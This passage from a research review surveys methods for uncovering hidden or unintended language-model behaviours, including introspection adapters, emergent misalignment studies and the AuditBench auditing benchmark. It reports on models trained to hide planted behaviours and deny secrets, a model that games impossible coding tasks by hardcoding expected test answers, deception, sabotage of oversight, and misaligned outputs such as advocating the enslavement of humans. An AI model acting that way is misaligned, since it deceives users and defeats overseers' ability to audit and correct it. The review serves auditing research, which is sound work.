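The agent also failed on the Gemma model that assumes its user is female. It could have exposed this assumption by asking what to wear to a wedding, but instead it reported shorter replies, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI. These differences appeared to be real, and the team attributes the failure to the test model, whose training had also changed it in more noticeable ways. That is a fair criticism of the test, but ordinary training can also have many side effects, and the harmful ones may not be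 the most noticeable. This search can therefore miss less noticeable behaviours, much as methods that read activations can.

### Testing side effects statistically

Anyone who looks for enough differences will find some by chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, propose possible side effects of a change to a model, then test each one on new data:

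1. They sort prompts into groups by topic, and collect replies to each prompt from the original model and the changed one.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. A second language model reads the hypothesis and a reply to a new prompt, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of one model or the other.
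4. A statistical test checks whether the scores for the two models' replies differ by more than chance would explain.

With 135 hypotheses and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each hypothesis, the test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

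p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / m

and accepts the first k hypotheses. If 41 of 135 pass, for example, the largest accepted p-value is at most 0.05 × 41/135, or about 0.015. The aim is that on average no more than 5% of accepted hypotheses are false.

To check the method, the team gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for each persona, at least one accepted hypothesis described it correctly, even though the prompts were about other traits. On average, 65% of the unrelated groups of prompts revealed the persona.

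They then studied three real changes to Llama models, using statements about personality and values, openings of texts about people and groups (BOLD), and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how many hypotheses passed on average over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 tested) | BOLD (50 tested) | TruthfulQA (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
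| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Some side effects were good. After training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the model rejected harm more consistently and was more supportive of human supervision. Pope and colleagues suspect it picked this up from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained using human feedback.

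Editing ten facts had stranger effects. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model often started writing about the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test that uses only yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. The model meant to forget Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or got facts wrong, but the effect was small and appeared almost only on BOLD, so a developer who used only the personality statements would have missed it.

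An accepted hypothesis can still be partly false. For example, a hypothesis that a model's replies are "shorter and less honest" could pass the test on length alone if the replies really are much shorter, because the second language model needs only one reliable clue to tell them apart. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses often combine several differences, and that the method may miss rare failures because it studies typical replies. At about nine cents per hypothesis, though, the method is cheap enough to run after each change to a model.

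### Asking a model about its own habits

Asking a model what it tends to do would take even less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are informative. They used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 models showed behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the sycophancy tests, for example, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

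| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
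| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar learned almost nothing from a model's description of itself unless the model had seen the test questions. Even then, asking about AI agents in general worked just as well, and other models' answers about themselves were at least as informative. They conclude that models mostly describe a generic AI assistant. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three strongest models tested did not do noticeably better.

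These results concern behaviours that researchers had already named, so they don't directly measure how well a model could reveal an unknown one. But a model that gives generic answers about its known behaviours is unlikely to report an unusual one. The results are also a reason for caution about the 2022 findings. A model that repeats a user's opinion is being sycophantic, but a model's stated wish to avoid being shut down may not predict what it would do.

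Extra training can make self-reports more specific. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a Llama model, then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have planted behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An automated auditor identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. On a model with 52 related habits, the adapter revealed 16 of them, but not their shared aim of pleasing reward models.

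The adapter can fail when a model differs from those it was trained on. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that it always detected one model's habit of inserting French phrases but never detected another's habit of switching entirely to French. In the second case, almost every reply described a habit the model did not have. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, also found this kind of training fragile, and improved it by blending the weights of pairs of training models to create more varied examples.

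Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model they want to audit. They take the model's average activation on prompts from its own fine-tuning data and subtract its average on neutral prompts, which gives a direction for whatever it learned. They then train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also encourages the model to describe the behaviour in English instead of performing it (by replying in French, for example). The auditor reads only text, but preparing the adapter requires access to the model's internals and fine-tuning data.

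They asked each model 100 questions and sampled five replies to each question, covering seven planted behaviours and one control model with none. At least one of the five replies described the right behaviour for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the adapter of Shenoy and colleagues. This measure is generous, because if each reply independently had a 20% chance of being right, at least one in five would be right 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The share of all replies that described a false habit fell from 59% to 29%, which is still high for an auditor who does not know the right answer.

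Some evidence suggests that the new adapter does more than repeat the fine-tuning data. When Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at different stages of the French-switching model's training, correct reports were rare until the model had learned the habit, then became much more common. A model trained only to give false answers to trivia questions also correctly reported a general tendency to say untrue things. But independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that a judge model had classed as general in this way.

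Planted behaviours are also easier to label than accidental ones. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They measured how each model's responses to harmful requests differed from its base model's, and trained an adapter to report the change. The adapter worked to some extent on new models, and even on kinds of harm left out of its training. But people had already defined all 13 categories of harm, and every label was based on a judge model's scores of the replies, so the adapter learned to report only known kinds of change.

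## How a discovered behaviour is judged good or bad

Every discovery method described so far ends with a person interpreting the results. That person has to decide whether the model really contains a contrast, such as one between honest and dishonest text. They also have to decide the contrast's sign, meaning which end is the honest one, and its value, meaning whether the honest end is the good one. Activations can show that a contrast exists, but they can't settle its sign or value without outside help.

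Determining which end of a discovered direction is good may take little human help. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one whose bristles hurt. For each pair, they computed the difference between an OpenAI model's representations of the two scenarios, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. They needed human labels only to determine which end of the direction meant "more pleasant". In the best of several set-ups, the direction identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs, compared with 74.6% for an older model trained on the whole labelled dataset.

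At that accuracy, a majority vote over 25 independently labelled pairs would give the right sign about 99.5% of the time. But no number of these labels could show that a more pleasant life is better, because someone who thinks duty matters more than pleasure would label the toothbrushes the same way.

### Why structure alone cannot settle the sign

Contrast-consistent search has the same loss when every answer flips, and activations vary equally along a direction and its reverse. Adding logical rules doesn't remove this symmetry. Burns and colleagues proposed finding the sign by joining two statements with "and". Let a and b be the truth values of two statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of "A and B" is then the smaller of the two, min(a, b). If every label flips, the joint statement gets the value

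1 − min(a, b) = max(1 − a, 1 − b)

Flipping the labels makes "and" follow the rule for "or" and vice versa, so the flipped labels still obey logic perfectly if the two words swap meanings. The proposed test works because researchers already know what the words mean.

Real data are less symmetrical than this. True statements may outnumber false ones in ordinary text, and a program could detect that one group is larger. But researchers have to assume that people write more true statements than false ones to call the larger group true, and that assumption would fail on a collection of myths.

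Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about people. They consider a program that knows everything a person would do and tries to infer what the person wants. The person's behaviour π depends on a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which describes how they turn wants into actions, so π = p(R). For any planner there is an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as its negative. It follows that

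(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it. Observing more behaviour can't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same actions in every situation. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the goal and the way of choosing actions makes the description hardly any longer in any reasonable computer language.

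Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case. They conclude that the program needs normative assumptions, which it cannot deduce from observation. Their theorem covers only actions. Activations contain more information, but a program that read them would still have to assume which internal states represent wanting something and which represent avoiding it.

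The sign people choose for a direction may be right for one kind of lie and wrong for another. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier method on Llama 3.3 70B. To get a direction, they averaged the model's activations while it played eight deceptive characters and subtracted the average for seven honest ones. Labelling the first group deceptive fixed the sign. They tested the direction on answers to hazardous questions, where the model sometimes denied knowing an answer that earlier tests had shown it knew. At the layer the benchmark uses, the direction had an AUROC of 0.148, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

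Reversing the direction would have raised the AUROC to 0.852 on these questions, but the reversed direction would have misranked every kind of lie that the original ranked correctly. The deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed, whereas 125 of the 139 lies in the test were denials of knowledge. Adding characters who deny what they know improved the ranking, but mostly because the new direction picked up the wording of denials, true or false.

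The sign can also depend on how researchers define a lie. Ying and colleagues paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted the true statements as lies because a user who gives this instruction expects falsehoods. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

### White lies and loyalty

Even if a method finds honesty perfectly and correctly identifies which end of the contrast is honest, people can disagree about whether the honest behaviour is good. Suppose someone is late for work after a night of partying, needs the job because of their family's circumstances, and wonders whether to tell the boss a white lie. The honest choice is to admit to the party. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will agree with that choice, but someone who judges actions by their results may not,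 since the lie could protect the family and do little harm.

DailyDilemmas is a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas with notes on which values support or oppose each action. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) examined 145 of them in which honesty conflicts with another value. The competing value was self-interest in 52, patience in 27 and loyalty in 18. Honesty may be the right choice in most of the conflicts with self-interest, but the conflicts with loyalty are harder to judge.

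In another of the dilemmas, a manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project and has to decide whether to report it. Suppose the colleague is also a friend. Reporting scores +1 for honesty and −1 for loyalty, and staying silent scores −1 and +1. If a is the importance of honesty and b the importance of loyalty, the totals are

reporting: a − b

staying silent: b − a

Reporting is better if a, the weight on honesty, is greater than b, the weight on loyalty. A method that reads activations might supply all four scores for honesty and loyalty, but it would not determine what the weights should be. Researchers could measure some of the weights a model reveals through its choices, and so learn how it ranks honesty and loyalty, but they would still have to decide whether that ranking is right.

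People would also disagree about whether a model should deny having hazardous knowledge. Some would want it to hide that it knows something dangerous, while others would want it to admit that it knows and refuse to explain.

### A method that starts from two words

People usually supply an unsupervised method's standard of good and bad through words. In Clark's method, AntiPaSTO, they choose only one pair of words for each value, such as "honest" and "dishonest". A template turns these two words into 800 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair might include the question "What is the capital of France?", but one describes the model as honest and the other as dishonest.

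The model processes both prompts without generating an answer, so nobody has to judge one. At the last token, the two activations are about 95% the same. If the model continued, it might answer "Paris" to one prompt and "Berlin" to the other. Clark reasons that the remaining difference, d, must reflect some of the information that determines the answer.

Simpler methods add a vector like d to the activations. AntiPaSTO instead trains an adjustment to the model's weights, with a setting α that can be +1, −1 or 0, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in d at the settings +1 and −1. The main part of the loss is

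cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the two settings push in opposite directions along d, with cosines of 0.8 and −0.8, the product of the cosines is −0.64. If both push the same way, with cosines of 0.8, the product is 0.64. Training minimises this product, so it favours pushes in opposite directions.

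A model could achieve this with extreme activations that turn its text into gibberish, so Clark adds a coherence constraint. It limits how much probability may move from some possible next tokens to others before a penalty applies:

limit = 0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

H is the entropy of the original model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. About 9% of the probability may move when the model is certain (H = 0), and about 31% when H = 1. A further constraint requires the model's preferences to shift in opposite directions at +1 and −1.

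Swapping δ₊ and δ₋ leaves their product unchanged, so the sign problem returns. The two words name the ends of the contrast, but the loss does not determine which setting leads to which end. Whether +1 makes the model more or less honest depends on the random start of training, so Clark checks with a small validation set.

### Results on everyday dilemmas

Clark tested the adjusted models on DailyDilemmas by having them answer yes or no to each proposed action. The main score, Steering F1, rewards answers that flip in the intended direction. It penalises flips in the wrong direction and any flips on 40 control questions about things like arithmetic and favourite colours. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-1B, a model with one billion parameters.

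| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped as intended | Honesty answers flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Prompts written by a language model | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| Simple "honest" or "dishonest" prompts | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Adding a fixed vector | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO changed far more of the intended answers than simple prompts did, but it also changed nearly half of the answers that honesty should not affect. Results for a larger model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, again suggest that the adjustment affects more than honesty. Moving α from −1 to +1 raised the model's average score by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on arithmetic and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences.

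Clark also illustrated the white lie to the boss with OLMo-3-7B-Think, which recommended the lie at every setting. The log-odds of "yes" were 0.625 without steering, 1.125 when steered towards honesty and 1.000 when steered towards dishonesty. Clark describes these changes as smooth and monotonic, but steering towards honesty made the model more likely to recommend the lie. This is only one example, though a reader would expect an illustration to show the method at its best.

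AntiPaSTO is also less reliable on larger models. With default settings, it beat simple prompts on five Gemma and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, although it scored only 5.5 on Gemma-3-4B. On larger models, most random starts failed. After further tuning, the best runs scored 43.9 on Gemma-3-12B and 25.7 on Qwen3-14B, but only 9.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, where simple prompts scored 19.9. Typical runs are likely to score lower than these.

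The training procedure does not favour honesty over other values. Clark used it with five other values, including ambition, friendliness and tradition, and it outperformed both kinds of prompt on all of them except courage. The procedure would run just as well with "loyal" and "disloyal". People choose the words, decide which way to push the model and how far, and supply the notes on DailyDilemmas that determine which flips count as correct.

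Persona vectors start from a trait's name and description, which a language model uses to write contrasting instructions meant to bring out or suppress the trait. The vector's sign is therefore known without calibration. But the description can also contain a value judgement. Lambert's example defines sycophancy as "excessive agreeableness and flattery", which leaves what counts as excessive up to the language model.

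### Moral judgements without labels

A model could perhaps supply the standard for judging a behaviour as well as the contrast. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether internal coherence maximization (ICM) can draw moral judgements from four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models labelled claims as true or false, and the researchers compared these labels with two collections of human judgements.

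The first collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." On a sample of 2,024, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and more accurate than those from prompted assistant versions of the same models. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

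The second collection, ETHICS, divides its questions by moral theory. With Llama 3.1 8B, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday right and wrong, and from about 58% to 80% on duties and justice. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. Mistral 7B reached 96% on everyday right and wrong.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities. Their results show that the models' labels agree with the benchmark answers, but those answers record opinion. The Norm Bank was released as a description of what its participants think, not as a standard to follow. ETHICS used annotators from the US, Canada and the UK, and discarded items on which too many disagreed. On the remaining items, moral knowledge and common opinion lead to the same answer, so high accuracy cannot show which one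 a model has.

If the same experiment were run in a society that accepts slavery, with a model trained on that society's writing and a benchmark built from its consensus, the model could also score 96% while labelling slavery as acceptable. Coherence would not reveal the mistake, because the society's writing would contain many defences of slavery that support one another.

For some questions, the distinction between what people think and what is true hardly matters. Politeness is a matter of convention, so a model that accurately represents what people think about resigning without notice also represents whether it is polite. Wrongness does not depend on convention in this way, at least for anyone who believes that a whole society can be mistaken about it. Researchers can look for factual questions where common belief is wrong and a measurement or a proof gives the right answer, but moral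 questions have no comparable source of answers that all sides accept.

A benchmark can also fail to distinguish what is the case from what ought to be. To test for social bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 claims. A model fails on a claim if it does not affirm the right. On average, base models failed on 12.0% of claims, assistants on 9.9%, and ICM on 4.1%. One claim is that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that labels this false may be describing what the North Korean government allows rather than expressing prejudice.

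Failure rates were much lower when the claims were reworded to state that people "should have" a right. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned human aspirations against bias. But the rates would also fall if the models had treated some of the original claims as questions about current law.

### Evidence for a general contrast between good and bad

If a model represented all bad behaviour along one contrast, people would have to decide only once which end was bad. The best evidence for such a contrast comes from emergent misalignment, in which training makes a model worse in more ways than anyone intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes spoke in favour of enslaving humans.

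*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models before and after training, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less so.

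The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. Training on bad data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, among others. Steering ordinary models with a single feature made up to 62% of their responses misaligned. The team searched a million web documents for text that matched the most influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So a model may have learned from human fiction to associate various kinds of bad behaviour with each other.

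Training a model on incorrect answers in one subject can also make it less honest. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in one subject, then tested it on MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its beliefs. On one part of MASK, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after incorrect mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Mixing 1% of bad medical data into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25% in a Qwen model and by 8% in the Llama model.

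The results were uneven, however. Training on incorrect mathematics had the opposite effect on the disinformation part of MASK. On another benchmark, the Llama model's overall deception rate was 26.9% before any extra training and 26.8% after training on severely insecure code.

### Evidence that bad behaviours come apart

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment depends on the training data rather than on a general switch to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away the prompt, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 set-ups. Rewriting the training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on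 average.

The directions that separate good responses from bad ones can differ between misaligned models. In versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04.

The team then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A developer who assumed that "bad" was the same direction, with the same sign, in both models would therefore have made this model worse.

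These findings don't rule out more limited shared structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned misaligned models. It ranked their attention heads, components that move information between tokens, and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every model. Wang and colleagues' models also shared a feature, whether they were trained on bad advice or bad code. Results may depend on the model and on whether researchers look for one direction or a small set of features.

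Some of the evidence for emergent misalignment may also reflect incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the effect almost immediately, but mainly because their answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, this rapid recovery largely disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviours have changed, and measures eight behaviours separately.

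Dishonesty is not a very unified category either. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction, but steering along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions for particular kinds of truth improved them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends choosing a separate probe for each kind of deception.

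In another experiment, researchers tried to make a model generally dishonest by training it on its own false answers. The model, Qwen 2.5 32B, guessed whether a man or a woman had written each blog post and was wrong 29% of the time. Training it on its wrong answers had nearly the same effect on unrelated honesty tests as training it on its right ones.

The researchers then selected persuasive wrong answers. A probe could recover the author's actual gender in 74% of these cases, so the model probably had information that contradicted its answer. Training on these answers made the model slightly more likely to adopt the Chinese Communist Party's framing of censored topics, but had no effect on its honesty in MASK.

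People who lie often have a motive and try to avoid being caught, so one lie is evidence about how they will behave elsewhere. A model's false statements seem to be weaker evidence about what it will do in other situations. Perhaps dishonesty spreads only when the training examples resemble a recognisable bad character, as the villain stories suggest. But telling the Qwen model during training that it was playing a deceiver made no consistent difference, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

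### How much a few human choices decide

Some researchers think a small amount of human input is enough. Clark compares choosing two words to labelling the centres of two clusters instead of every example in them. Freire and colleagues needed labels only to choose between two signs, which is one bit of information. Even for a ranking of nine values, 19 yes-or-no answers could pick out one order, because there are 9! = 362,880 possible orders and log₂ 362,880 is about 18.5. People could discuss 19 questions much more carefully than tens of thousands of preference labels. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share many of the necessary assumptions.

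The opposing view is that these few bits contain the whole normative question. Two words are enough only because the model has already learned their meaning from vast amounts of human writing. Each choice matters far more than an ordinary label. One wrong label among 13,000 hardly affects training, but with the wrong sign, even a perfect method for increasing honesty would increase dishonesty instead. A ranking of values also leaves out how much each one counts. Even for someone who usually puts honesty first, loyalty to a friend might justify lying about a surprise party but not about fraud.

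The first view is largely right about which side of a familiar contrast is which, since almost everyone can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one when they know the facts. It is less convincing about which behaviour is better. Two developers could use the same model and method, disagree about when loyalty justifies a lie, and build assistants that behave differently. Measuring the model's activations would not show which developer was right.

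Because there is evidence against using a single contrast, developers also have more choices to make. They may have to check the sign separately for each kind of lie and decide separately about each kind of conflict between values. That could still take far less work than collecting preference labels, but people would have to decide the cases they are most likely to disagree about.

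## How to check that a discovered behaviour is real

Before people decide whether a behaviour is good or bad, they need to know that the model really has it. Unsupervised methods are meant for cases without reference answers, so researchers have to test them on cases where they know the answer and hope the results also apply to the others.

A method can report a behaviour that the model does not have (a false discovery) or miss one that it does have. Missed behaviours may go unnoticed because these methods give no warning when they fail. A method can also create a behaviour, for example by adding a steering vector that pushes the activations into a state no ordinary prompt would produce. The model then does exactly what the method reported, so people can easily mistake the created behaviour for a discovery.

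False discoveries matter most when real behaviours are rare. Suppose an audit considers 1,000 possible behaviours, and the model has 10 of them. A method that detects 60% of the real behaviours and wrongly reports 5% of the others will return 6 real findings and about 50 false ones. An auditor needs to know both rates, but testing a method only on models with a hidden behaviour cannot show how often it raises a false alarm on a model without one.

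### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

The usual test is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the method finds it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave hints about the word "gold" without ever saying it. Another gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, but claimed not to know the user's gender. One of the most effective ways to uncover the secrets was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which worked better than tools that read activations.

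Researchers can accidentally make a planted behaviour too easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues had only 300 conversations about the secret word and 500 examples about gender. Training on so little data can leave artificial biases in a model's activations, which would make methods that read activations look unrealistically good. The team therefore mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. They also told the automated auditor what kind of secret to look for, so their experiment tested elicitation rather than discovery.

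### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger and more varied test, *AuditBench*, which consists of the 56 models on which Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter. Its 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri's team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictitious AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audits, they used a hidden instruction to tell every model that it was PRISM-4.

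When questioned, many of these models gave replies that revealed their planted behaviour. The team therefore collected these replies and had a language model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts. The milder training taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stricter training also penalised the originals. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and these two kinds of training gives 56 models.

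An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge model matched any guess to the right answer. The team ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, without a chat format | 58.0% |
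| Messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Fixed openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the auditor received all the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The auditor often neglected them, and it never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

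Having the model write the user's messages exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic. The model invented users who claimed to work there, so the auditor compared how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor identified this behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, but rarely did so with chat alone.

Tools that read activations were less useful overall but sometimes gave the auditor useful leads. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming in that model, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

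Steering towards honesty made the auditor worse because it often caused the models to report faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its effort on these false leads.

The scoring hides much of this problem. The auditor is told that every model has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not count against it if the tenth is right. AuditBench therefore measures how often tools miss a behaviour, but reveals little about false discoveries. Google DeepMind tested its agent for comparing models more strictly in this respect, by also running it on identical copies. On AuditBench, a guess that does not match the planted behaviour may even be correct, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's own behaviours.

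### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make their models easier to audit. Some of the behaviours they planted are also odd, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects. The probe that Wen and colleagues tested raises the same concern, since it worked on planted code flaws but not on natural ones. But natural faults could be easier to find, because models have not been specially trained not to confess most of them.

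The AuditBench results depend heavily on how the team planted the behaviour and trained the model not to confess it. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. With plain-text continuation, the auditor succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like the models auditors will face.

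Censored Chinese models let researchers run a test without planting anything. Qwen models often make false statements about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they apparently know the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) collected 90 questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately. To get reference answers, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and extracted more than 1,500 facts. They kept only facts that appeared at least three times and were confirmed by another model.

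They then tried to make two Qwen models tell the truth. Three techniques worked best:

- giving the model a document to continue, in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one
- putting 16 of the model's own truthful answers to other questions in the prompt
- fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, where it raised the share of facts revealed over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have learned these facts before fine-tuning.

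However, the techniques may not specifically bring out honesty. Filling the prompt with answers to random chat questions also helped, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues think some of the best techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information.

Two of their results support the objection to planted behaviours. Having the model write the user's messages was among the best techniques on AuditBench and on the models with secrets, but it made the Qwen models less honest. Sparse autoencoders had helped uncover planted secrets, but on the censored topics they revealed little that was not already obvious from the text.

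Detecting the false statements was easier than preventing them. When the team asked a Qwen model to assess one of its own responses, presented as another model's, it did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. A linear probe did about as well on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. The team had trained the probe on pairs of identical statements, such as one that the blue whale is the largest mammal, with one copy following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. These comparisons left out responses that were hard to classify as true or false, so the detectors would probably do worse in ordinary use. The wording of the question also mattered. When the team asked the smaller model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

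No technique removed all the false statements. The censorship is natural only in that nobody trained it in for the experiment; the developers presumably trained it in deliberately for other reasons. Casademunt and colleagues also knew which topics to ask about, so their test measures how well a method elicits known facts, not whether it could have discovered the censorship.

### Fine-tuning to test a suspicion

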